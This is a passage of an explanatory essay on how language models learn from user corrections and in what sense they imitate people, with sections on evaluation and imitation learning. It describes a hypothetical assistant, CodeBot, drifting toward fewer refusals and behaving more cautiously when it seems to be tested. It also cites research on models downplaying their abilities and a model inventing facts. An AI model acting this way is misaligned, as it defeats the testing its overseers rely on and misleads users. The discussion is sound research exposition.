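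Later retraining on users' conversations, which OpenAI does, is slower and less certain. Developers collect conversations, filter them, turn some into training examples, and test the new version before release, and a single correction can be lost along the way. The correction about dates probably shouldn't be kept, because an American company would correct the assistant the other way. Someone has to decide whether a correction applies to everybody, applies only to one customer, or is mistaken.

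There is less evidence for the last row of the table. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating on new data, was not yet used at scale in leading models. It also noted that developers reveal little about how often they update their models. Later work on agents, which are models that software allows to take actions such as running code, is consistent with this. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) says that the usual ways of improving agents are to control what information they receive and what they may do while running.

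### Is in-context learning really learning?

A correction works while the weights stay fixed because of in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Tom Brown and colleagues, who used it in 2020 for a language model's ability to work out a new task from its input, using knowledge from pretraining. The input may contain instructions or a few solved examples. Given "cat → tac, dog → god, bird →", most language models will continue with "drib".

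One side of the dispute holds that the model only recognises a task it already has. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treated pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that under mild assumptions a model can pick out the right task from few examples, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. The correction about dates fits their account well, because pretraining text contains plenty of code for both date formats and the user's remark only has to indicate which one applies.

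A 2022 experiment by Sewon Min and colleagues seemed to support this view. They replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and performance fell only slightly. But Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that the probabilities behind the answers almost always depended on the labels. They also found that models could learn truly new tasks from the input, though the examples did not fully overcome preferences acquired in pretraining.

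Weights can also override a plain statement in the input. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) compares a model before and after fine-tuning on invented facts about where people live. One prompt contained the statement that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg, followed by a question about where Cxx1h lives. Before fine-tuning, the model gave Kjheergg a probability of almost 100%. Afterwards, it gave Kjheergg 16% and Kxxh, a different invented city, 64%. In three of the five examples shown, the fine-tuned model still gave the answer in the prompt. A user's correction is therefore most likely to fail where training has strongly favoured a different answer.

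Whether all this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. A standard one in computer science, "probably approximately correct" learning, requires that after enough examples

probability (error rate on new cases ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for whatever small values of ε and δ one chooses, provided the new cases come from the same source as the examples. Nothing in the definition refers to weights, so in-context learning can satisfy it, as de Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*

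*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* tested how well models learn from examples in the prompt, using four language models and nine families of formal tasks, such as those in which a string of symbols must follow a rule. Prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. As the number of examples grew, accuracy rose steadily, and the choice of model and the style of the prompt mattered less. But the models picked up regularities of the particular prompt, so their accuracy fell when the test cases differed from the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that the mechanism is not a robust way to learn.

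The formal definition doesn't cover cases from a different source, so in-context learning still counts as learning under it despite these failures. But they do count against calling it learning in the everyday sense, in which somebody who has learned a rule can apply it in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a new colleague who hears that the company puts the day first will also read 03.04.26 as 3 April.

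### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of context can be written as a change to the weights, even though the computer never makes one. Language models of the usual type, transformers, consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a small network that processes the result. Call the attention layer's output for the current token *a* when the context is missing and *a*′ when it is present, and let *W* be the first set of weights in the small network. The block produces the same output without the context if *W* changes by

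ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ |a|²

where aᵀ is *a* written as a row and |a| is its length.

Suppose *a* is (1, 0) and *a*′ is (1, 2), and one unit of the network has weights of 3 and 1. Its sum is 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula changes the weights by (2, 0), to 5 and 1, so the unit now gives 5 for (1, 0) without the context. This is the smallest change that has the required effect, and it doesn't alter the result for any input at right angles to *a*. Mathematicians call such a change rank-1.

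The main theorem covers a single block without skip connections. Nearly all modern models have these connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. An appendix extends the result to stacks of blocks with skip connections by adding a second adjustment. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the text and to blocks with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step. When Dherin and colleagues compared the two calculations in a ten-layer transformer, the results differed by about one part in a million.

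The equivalent weight change also depends on the token the model is processing, so no single new set of weights exactly reproduces the context's effect. A correction to the date format corresponds to a different temporary change at every token, whereas a gradient update gives the model one new set of weights for all later inputs.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes that build up token by token as a series of gradient updates. They acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way, and that theirs can be even when the model's weights are random. So the formula alone can't show that a model learns anything from its input. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence. Given the same examples, the token-by-token changes and fine-tuning reduced the loss in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. But the task was to predict simple linear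 functions, which is very different from reading a user's complaint.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how they changed the output probabilities of language models trained on ordinary text. They called the equivalence of the two an open hypothesis, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still describes the theory as unsettled. It cites transformers that had apparently learned to fit a line to the examples in their input by least squares, a standard statistical method. These transformers failed when the prompts came from a different distribution, but a program that really used least squares would not have failed.

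### Notes from past failures

Developers can make lessons last by saving them as text. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a model attempts a task, receives feedback such as an error message, and writes a comment on what went wrong. The software adds the comment to the input for the next attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls loops of this kind structurally identical to reinforcement learning, except that the accumulated text changes instead of the weights. Deleting the text therefore removes the improvement, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning keeps its improvement without a record of its earlier attempts.

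Some systems keep a "playbook" of lessons from one task to the next. *RIZZ* (2026) describes one called Agentic Context Engineering, in which a model writes down strategies, reflects on the results and reorganises the collection. A known risk is that repeated rewriting gradually removes useful detail. RIZZ keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task, because a rule that helps with one kind can do harm in another. A rule enters the shared playbook only after evidence from several kinds of task supports it. In such a system, "put the day first" would be kept only for the company whose files need it.

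*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent rewrite a whole folder of files, including the programs that select what the model will read, after each round of attempts.

Notes can also cause something like forgetting. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) tests saved lessons on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, and tracks tasks that an agent solved in recent rounds but no longer solves. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model's attempts vary, but revising the notes can also remove a line the agent needed to solve a task.

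### A placebo for lessons

A model may do better after reading about its errors for reasons other than the content of the lesson. The extra text could have changed how the model approaches the task, or the model may have benefited from another try. İşcan (2026) used placebos to test these possibilities in *Form, Not Content?*, and registered the comparisons and thresholds in advance.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 1.5 billion weights, and 40 tasks chosen because earlier attempts had failed. The model had four attempts per task under each condition, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests. One part of the experiment put the lessons in the prompt. Software sorted the errors into types and chose one of six repair strategies. One placebo kept the task and the layout but replaced the facts about the error with filler, and another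 supplied facts about errors from a different task.

The other part stored the lessons in a small set of additional weights, trained on 1,964 examples of failed code and its errors from 236 other tasks. The placebo for this part used the same examples but paired the errors with the wrong tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved, lessons in the prompt | Tasks solved, lessons by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
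| Real lessons | 10 | 8 |
| Same layout, no content | 12 | – |
| Errors matched with the wrong tasks | 8 | 10 |
| No lessons (baseline) | 7 | 8 |

Real lessons in the prompt beat the baseline by three tasks, enough to meet the threshold for that comparison. But İşcan also required them to beat each placebo by five tasks, and the filler did better than the lessons. Without the placebos, the result could have been mistaken for a modest success. Fine-tuning on real lessons brought no gain over the baseline. Training reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.002 on the real examples and from 0.49 to 0.001 on the scrambled ones. Because the model fit the scrambled examples just as closely, the low loss was not evidence that it had learned to repair code.

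The null result doesn't show that the lessons were useless. The real lessons and the filler led to different outcomes on only six of the 40 tasks, far too few to detect a small benefit, and İşcan did not test whether the two were equivalent. The prompts also differed somewhat in length and vocabulary. İşcan planned to run stricter hidden tests only if the result was positive, so they were not run. A model this small may also be unable to solve a hard problem even with an accurate description of its error. In a related comparison, models with 0.5 billion weights solved 27.5% of 40 tasks, and those with 1.5 billion solved 60%.

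Studies of larger models have reported gains. İşcan cites work in which feedback about the type of error improved ChatGPT's code, and work in which reinforcement learning on the results of running code succeeded in models with at least 8 billion weights. These results don't contradict the null result, because the models were larger and the methods often different. But very few of the positive studies that İşcan reviewed had a placebo of the same form, and other researchers have traced a substantial part of the reported gains to extra attempts. İşcan withdrew one of his own positive results because the method that seemed better had been allowed 12 attempts, while its rivals had 8. Large models may well use the content of lessons, as they do when they repair an error within a single answer, but a comparison with blind retrying can't establish this.

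### Systems whose weights change during use

Some simple systems do learn from their users' corrections. The junk filter in the email program Thunderbird keeps counts of words in wanted and unwanted messages, and updates them when the user marks a message as junk. The change lasts, and it affects only that user's mail. Google's much larger system for predicting clicks on advertisements, which its engineers described in 2013, trained continuously on new clicks.

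Test-time training changes a model's weights for a particular input. In a 2020 method by Yu Sun and colleagues, an image classifier trains briefly on a photograph before classifying it, by predicting how far copies of the photograph have been rotated. The photograph needs no label, because the program knows how far it rotated each copy. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion weights and a set of visual puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained a small set of additional weights on variations of its solved examples. Accuracy rose to as much as six times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The additional weights were used only for that puzzle, so what the model learned from it did not carry over to the next one.

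Continual learning would make the changes last, which Richard Sutton and others think an intelligent system must do. It is commercially attractive because a programming assistant with fixed weights and no notes can repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model could also lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since the same weights produce its skills and its refusals.

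### What would happen to testing before release?

Government institutes and other outside testers examine a fixed model, and their findings apply until the developer releases a new version. The Initiative argues that with continual learning, those findings would soon stop applying, because people would be using a model that nobody had tested.

It illustrates the problem with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then keeps learning from users. CodeBot gets better at exploiting software weaknesses by discussing them with security researchers. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and updates that reward user satisfaction gradually make it refuse less. It may also come to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. These changes can happen without an attacker. Testing CodeBot continuously would not fully solve the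 problem, because the tests could become training material.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how fast a real model would drift. A developer could also collect a day's updates, test the resulting model overnight and release it in the morning. The model would then stay fixed during each test, but the process would be expensive, and it would be much harder if every user had a separate set of weights.

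Saved notes already raise a milder version of the same problem. A tester who examines a model with an empty memory doesn't see how it behaves after months of accumulated instructions. The Initiative considers this easier to fix, because a harmful document can be deleted, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But someone has to find the document first, which may be hard in a system that rewrites its own playbook after every task.

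The Initiative suggests responses including logging what a model has learned in use, separating the weights that may change from those that produce safe behaviour, and having regulators monitor models continuously. It also proposes requiring a new evaluation once a model has drifted a set distance from the tested version. The size of the weight change would be a poor measure of that distance. Tsui's fine-tuning on corrections greatly changed a model's behaviour by adding a small set of weights, and an equally small change could make a model comply with a request it previously refused.

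## In what sense does a language model imitate people?

Training makes a language model's output resemble text that people wrote, and engineers call this imitation. Around 1900, the sociologist Gabriel Tarde and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin used the word just as loosely, for any influence of one mind on another, according to the article on imitation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Most researchers now use it only for copying the form of someone's action because one observed it. A language model imitates people in the old sense. The narrow sense is harder to apply, because it is unclear what the form of an action is when the action is writing.

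### Form and result

Suppose a father picks up a toy block by wrapping his whole hand around it, and his daughter then picks up a block too. In the narrow sense, she has imitated him only if she uses the same grip because she saw him use it. She might instead have used that grip by chance, or because no other grip is practical.

Researchers use a two-action test to find out whether a child is imitating. She sees someone lift a block with a whole-hand grip on some trials and a fingertip grip on others, and if her grip tends to match the one she has just seen, she is imitating. In another method, the ghost control, some children see only the result, a block rising with nobody holding it. If children use the whole-hand grip after watching a person use it but not after watching the block rise by itself, that suggests imitation. This is weaker evidence than a match in the two-action test, because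 seeing a person handle the block may just make children more interested in it.

A child who gets the block into the air in her own way is emulating. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) notes that researchers have used this term for copying the end result, the movements of the objects or the demonstrator's intention without copying the demonstrator's method.

Imitation, unlike emulation, raises what psychologists call the correspondence problem. You can't see your own face, so to copy a raised eyebrow, your brain has to turn something you see into a movement you only feel. With an okay sign, you can watch your own fingers and adjust them until they look like someone else's. One theory is that people learn to link the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it when they see and do the same thing at once, as when a parent copies a baby's smile. An experiment supports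 this theory. Researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw somebody move an index finger. Afterwards, watching an index finger move activated the muscles of their little finger more than those of their index finger.

In *Imitation reconsidered* (2014), the philosophers Ellen Fridland and Richard Moore argue that copying the form of a behaviour counts as imitation only if the imitator recognises that the behaviour is directed at a goal and cares about reproducing the precise technique.

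### Copying steps that do nothing

Children sometimes copy a technique even when they can see that parts of it do nothing, which researchers call overimitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. Some of the steps had no effect. When the box was opaque, both groups copied these steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children still copied them. Later studies found overimitation in adults and in several cultures, but not in other apes.

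Children may copy everything a person does on purpose and sort out later which parts matter, or they may copy to fit in with the person. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested these explanations on 89 children, most of them aged five. In the main groups, each child saw one experimenter tear up a colleague's drawing and another comfort the victim. One of the two then showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, adding four useless steps, including clapping and pushing a lever. The children copied the bully's useless steps as often as the helper's.

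Then the other experimenter took a marble out directly. Copying fell in both groups, but stayed above the normal level only among children who had learned the useless steps from the helper. Children seem to copy at first regardless of who is demonstrating, and to let their feelings about the person influence them once they know there is another way.

### The same tests on a language model

A simple two-action test for language models would be to train one copy of a model on text that uses the spelling "colour" and another on text that uses "color", then compare what they write. The experiment on invented home towns came close to this, since fine-tuning sometimes made the model name the city from its training text instead of the one in its input. A model's output therefore depends causally on its training text, as the narrow definition requires.

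Some resemblances between a model's output and what people write don't count as imitation. If a model answers 408 to 17 × 24, it agrees with the people who have worked out that product, but so would any method that works, because there is only one correct answer.

In the ghost control, the observer sees what happened but not who did it or how. Pretraining is similar because the model gets finished text without a record of the writer's typing, pauses or deleted drafts. Speech would include more of how the words were produced. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that a person learning a language also gets intonation and gesture, which writing mostly leaves out.

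This makes a language model look like an emulator, which reproduces the result of an action by its own means. But with text it is hard to separate the form of the action from its result, because word order is part of both. Subiaul and colleagues had monkeys, orangutans and preschool children touch pictures on a screen in a certain order. The pictures changed places on every trial, so there was no fixed hand movement to copy, only the order of the items. A model that reproduces the way people order words copies form in this more abstract sense, though it never observes anyone producing the order.

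Some texts give a model more form to copy than others. A worked solution to a mathematics problem records the steps, while an answer key records only the results.

Learning from products isn't necessarily worse than learning from actions. The encyclopedia describes an experiment in which successive groups built the tallest towers they could from raw spaghetti. Groups that saw only the previous group's finished tower improved just as much as groups that watched it being built.

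A language model has no correspondence problem. It reads and writes tokens from the same vocabulary, so the training program can compare its output with the target directly. A robot that learns from videos of human hands has the problem because its gripper has different joints.

The remaining two conditions come from Fridland and Moore. Pretraining doesn't require a model to care about technique, but the loss has a similar effect because it covers every token, including useless ones. If the recipes in the training text usually open with a childhood memory, the model will learn to open recipes that way. Pretraining also resembles the first phase of the marble experiment, because the update doesn't depend on whether the writer was admirable. Children later reconsidered what they had copied. With a language model, developers do much of this reconsidering when they filter the text and choose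 the demonstrations.

Whether a language model recognises goals is disputed. A model can predict the second half of a complaint to an airline more easily if it internally represents that the writer wants a refund. Training may well produce such a representation. But a representation that helps predict what people with a certain goal write need not amount to recognising the goal, and the model's text isn't enough to tell whether it does.

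### Imitation engines

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) call language models "imitation engines". As developmental psychologists they know the narrow definition of imitation, but they are interested in it as the way knowledge and skills pass from one person to another. They see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library, which gives people access to what others have already found out. They think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is, because that treats it as an individual agent.

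They contrast this kind of transmission with the search for truth. A child or a scientist forms an idea of how something works, acts on it and revises it when the result isn't what they expected. Culture needs both, since imitation would be useless if nobody discovered anything worth imitating.

Yiu and colleagues tested whether language models could find new uses for familiar objects. In one question, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee but doesn't help, while the pot can hold the cup. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* describes another question, in which someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The answer is the teapot, because one can trace around its base. For comparison,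 participants also said which object went best with the missing tool, which requires only familiar associations.

| Participants | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

The researchers put the same questions to five language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of Claude. The models did almost as well as people on the associations. On the problems, they did much worse than the children and tended to pick objects like the coffee lid.

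In another set of experiments, children played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks, or combinations of blocks, set it off. The researchers then described the children's observations in words to several language models and asked which blocks worked, and the models did poorly. The children had a clear advantage because they could choose what to try next, while the models were given only the results of the children's trials.

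Yiu and colleagues draw a general method from this. If a system trained on text can do something, people could in principle acquire that ability from what others pass on. If it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. The first inference is sound, and one striking result is that correct grammar can be learned from text alone. The second is risky because a model may fail for lack of size or training, and a later one may succeed with the same kind of data. The models in these tests are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu went further, saying that these models could summarise conventional wisdom but not improve on it as a young person can. The experiments support a more modest claim about how models did on two kinds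 of task in 2023.

### Parrots, simulators and actors

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings together words and phrases according to how they combined in its training text, without any link to their meaning. When the result makes sense, they argued, it is because readers habitually look for the intention behind a sentence and supply one even though nobody had it.

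Real parrots may be better imitators than the parrot metaphor implies, since the encyclopedia lists African greys among the animals reported to copy body movements. The philosophical dispute over the metaphor, though, is about meaning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that the metaphor suited early language models but want to stop using it. They argue that it groups language models with parrots as things that don't speak as humans do, which suggests that the models must also be worse at what they do. They also worry that people who think of a chatbot as a parrot will underestimate its risks and see less need to regulate it.

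The worry about risk is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the parrot metaphor is false. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., 2021) claims that language models produce text without reference to meaning, and that could be true even of a system that solves very hard problems. But the metaphor misleads anyone who takes it as a forecast of what models will be able to do.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, published on the website of the AI safety company Conjecture, offers a different picture. Janus thought that a model trained to predict text was different from an agent that pursues a built-in goal. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, such an agent was one of several kinds of powerful AI that early writers on AI safety had imagined. Given the opening of a story, a text-predicting model can continue with a general who wants to win a war or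 with a pacifist who wants to end it. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a general does but have no goals themselves. On this view, a model produces particular characters depending on its input, rather than imitating people in general.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role. This lets people say that the character believes or hides something without saying that the model does. The proposal's best example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that also fits all the answers. It had never settled on one, just as an actor playing somebody who is thinking of a number need not think of one. A model that first writes the object down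 in its reasoning would be committed to it, as long as the software keeps that text in the input.

Role play can also hide a model's abilities. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answer as 1,296 imaginary children aged one to six. The questions tested whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs, for example that someone who was out of the room when a toy was moved will look for it where it used to be. The models answered correctly more often, and in more complex language, when the imaginary child was older. A model can therefore give a wrong answer because it is successfully portraying someone who would get the question wrong. The result also suggests that models use information about who is supposed to be speaking, which is one thing they would have to do to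 recognise a writer's goals.

The idea of role play needs some adjustment for a finished chatbot, because fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models wrote most of the demonstrations of that character, so the model may not imitate any particular person.

### Predicting an author and being one

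Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that language models are trained to predict what people write, and that this can be much harder than writing it. He was replying to an argument people sometimes make, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads 8633 has to find the factors to predict what comes next. If it can't, and treats the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor as equally likely, its loss at that point is 3.18, counting the number as one token. A model that can factorise has a loss close to zero. With larger primes, multiplying stays easy, but factorising soon becomes practically impossible. Similarly, researchers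 writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what they measured, but the model has to predict it.

Predicting a bad speller's text also requires more information than the speller has, because the model must capture which words that person misspells and how. Yudkowsky concluded that performance on the training task is not limited to human ability, and that a system that does the task well would probably not think as humans do.

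Critics accepted that there is no such ceiling but objected to the comparison of difficulty. A brain also predicts its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as impossible as predicting every web page. The important question is how well a system with limited resources does in practice. If you played rock, paper, scissors and saw your opponent's moves in advance, but in an unbreakable code, you would have to break the code to win every round, but you could win a third of the rounds by choosing at random. The difficulty of perfect play is therefore no guide to the ability of a player who wins a third of the time. For a limited system, the way to predict somebody's regular mistakes that takes the least computation may also be to go through the same steps that lead the person to make them, which would make its prediction closer to imitation.

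A further reply proposed testing the disagreement by asking a model to predict how a news story will end, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought. If the first does, the model has learned something about the world that people don't put into words. The answer may well differ between subjects.

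In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes how a model came to be, and that people wrongly use it to describe what goes on inside the model. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either.

His main example is research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line already has. The researchers found that the model had learned to represent this count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions. A separate internal feature for every possible count would take up too much room, and a single quantity that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The model compares the count with the width of the line by, in effect, rotating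 such curves. This geometric mechanism helps the model predict the next token, but nobody wrote it into the training text.

Alexander is right that the training task doesn't determine the mechanism, and this counts against the word "imitator" as much as against "predictor". His claim that humans are also predictors is less secure, because it relies on the unproven theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensation. The training task also visibly affects what a model writes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, where a person would normally have admitted to not knowing.

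### What reinforcement learning changes

All these positions start from models trained on text. Reinforcement learning also influences the weights, as a variation on the two-action test shows. If one copy of a pretrained model is rewarded for short solutions and another copy for long ones, their outputs will diverge. Both copies learned from the same human writing, so the difference comes from the scoring rule.

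When a program checks the answers, psychologists would call this trial and error rather than emulation. An emulator sees the result that somebody else achieved, whereas the model's training receives only a score, and the correct answer stays inside the checking program. When the score depends on human preferences, people still shape the output, but by judging it rather than by providing an example to copy.

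Imitation is still the starting point, because the model's first attempts come from probabilities it learned from text. Zhu and colleagues concluded that training on failed attempts refines abilities a model already has. But running code or checking a proof gives a result that doesn't depend on what anyone has written. This is a narrow form of the contact with the world that Yiu and colleagues attribute only to innovators, so their sharp distinction between imitation and innovation is difficult to apply to newer models.

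Kempt and Lavie examine what this means for reasoning in models trained first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. To multiply 17 by 24, such a model writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and both results are then in its input when it adds them. The written steps can therefore help the model reach the answer. Kempt and Lavie also cite a mathematical result that transformers which write out intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than those that must answer at once.

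They call this "simulated reasoning" and argue that it is reasoning. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but simulating addition produces the actual sum, and they claim that reasoning is like addition in this respect. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they think behaviour alone can meet this definition. They point out that people also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and often use a method correctly without knowing why it works.

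Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that people reason from theories about what causes what, so they can rule out some events as impossible whatever the data suggest. They say a model works only from patterns in data and may treat two cases as alike when they look alike on the surface. Kempt and Lavie agree that models lack common sense and that this makes their reasoning brittle. But they reply that most people usually rely on experience and habit too, and that it is unfair to hold models to the standard of Aristotle or Newton.

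Much of this disagreement is about how to define reasoning. Anyone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will say Kempt and Lavie have described a very useful substitute for reasoning. But their argument shows that "it only imitates reasoning" is a weak objection when the imitation gets the right answer to a new problem. They sometimes overstate their case, as when they say that a model learns from its own output and improves itself, which within a single answer is only in-context learning.

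The written steps may also be a poor guide to what the model is doing. Kempt and Lavie describe experiments in which the model still solved the task when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning, but failed when it had neither. In those cases, the model seems to have benefited from the extra computation rather than the words. Kempt and Lavie also mention signs that reasoning models develop shortcuts that are no longer ordinary language. If further reinforcement learning encourages this, the models' reasoning will look less and less like what people write.

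### One person's way of thinking

Most claims about imitation concern people in general. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can adopt one particular person's way of thinking. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and split the introductions into four parts, from the background of the problem to the solution. They then had a model work out how a given researcher would approach a problem in that researcher's most recent topic.

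In one version, the model could read the researcher's papers on earlier topics. Copying a favourite method from those papers would rarely help, because the new problem came from a different field. In an easier version, the model could read other papers on the same recent topic. Three senior doctoral students judged 100 outputs for each version.

| Model and material | No relation to the researcher | Copies earlier work | Tries to follow the thinking, fails | Transfers the thinking |
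|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, same topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, same topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

When given only the earlier topics, both models mostly borrowed specific techniques or experimental set-ups from the old papers. This is like copying the steps for opening the puzzle box even though the box has changed.

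Further training made this worse. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, each on the work of many researchers, with a short profile identifying each researcher. This lowered the loss on the researchers' text, and the output shared more words and phrases with what they had written. But the Qwen model became worse at framing problems as the researcher would, and its score for this fell from 3.51 to 2.71 on a five-point scale.

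These results warrant caution. Scientists polish the introduction to a paper with help from colleagues and reviewers, so it may be a poor record of how they think. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, gave the scores on the five-point scale, and the three students agreed with each other only moderately. The task may also be very hard for anybody. A doctoral student who had read all of a supervisor's papers might struggle to predict how the supervisor would approach a problem in a new field, and without testing such students we can't tell whether 2% is a low score.

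## What does a model acquire from demonstrations?

Engineers also use "imitation" as a technical term. Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a program from records of a task done well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls the source of these records the expert, which may be a person, a slow but reliable algorithm or another model.

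### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats a demonstration as a list of pairs, each containing a situation and the expert's action in it. For a self-driving car, a pair might be a camera image and the angle at which the driver held the wheel. Training uses the usual loop, with the driver's angle as the target. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trace the method to 1964 work by Bernard Widrow, whose rule for artificial neurons matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is also behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

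The model acquires a policy, in this case a mapping from situations to the expert's actions. The records don't include the driver's goal, what she would have done on another road, or how close she came to choosing differently. For a crossroads, the record contains only "turn right". In a related method, knowledge distillation, the expert is another network, and the model trains on all of that network's probabilities, such as 80% for right and 20% for left.

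Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested how far robots can go beyond repeating recorded actions. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to do the same task in its own surroundings. In the easiest version, the robot's scene is identical to the one in the video. In harder versions, the objects are in different places, or look different but serve the same purpose. In the hardest, the robot has to reach the same goal with another kind of object. For example, if the person made tea with a tea bag, the robot may have only matcha powder and need to stir it in.

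The nine models tested did about equally well on the first three versions and much worse on the fourth. Each succeeded less than 13% of the time on tasks missing from its training. Ten paired demonstrations of a new task brought large gains, so the robots could extend their skills with little new data, but they still needed demonstrations to do so.

### How small errors add up

A driving program's mistake changes what its camera records a moment later, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one email doesn't affect which email arrives next. Suppose a driving program cloned from an expert errs in 1% of the situations the expert met. That rate suggests one mistake in 100 decisions. But the mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, and the 1% rate doesn't measure how well the program drives there.

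Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the expert's situations, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which doesn't rule out the program going wrong at every step. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the bound would be 1.

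The bound describes the worst case. If the first mistake made every later step wrong too, the program would go wrong at 37 of the 100 steps on average. In many tasks, mistakes do less damage. Suppose a model has to continue an alternating row of black and white beads and looks only at the last bead. Each time it picks the wrong colour, the beads that follow are out of step until a second mistake corrects them. According to a formula by Matti Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote, an error rate of 1% then leaves an average of 29 of 100 beads in the wrong place. The average is 0.5 for a row of 10 and 1.9 for a row of 20, so doubling the length of a short row nearly quadruples the number of misplaced beads.

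### Asking the expert again

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good driver rarely shows how to get back from the edge of the road. The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, collects examples where the learner actually ends up:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
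3. Have the expert label each of these with the right action.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train again and repeat.

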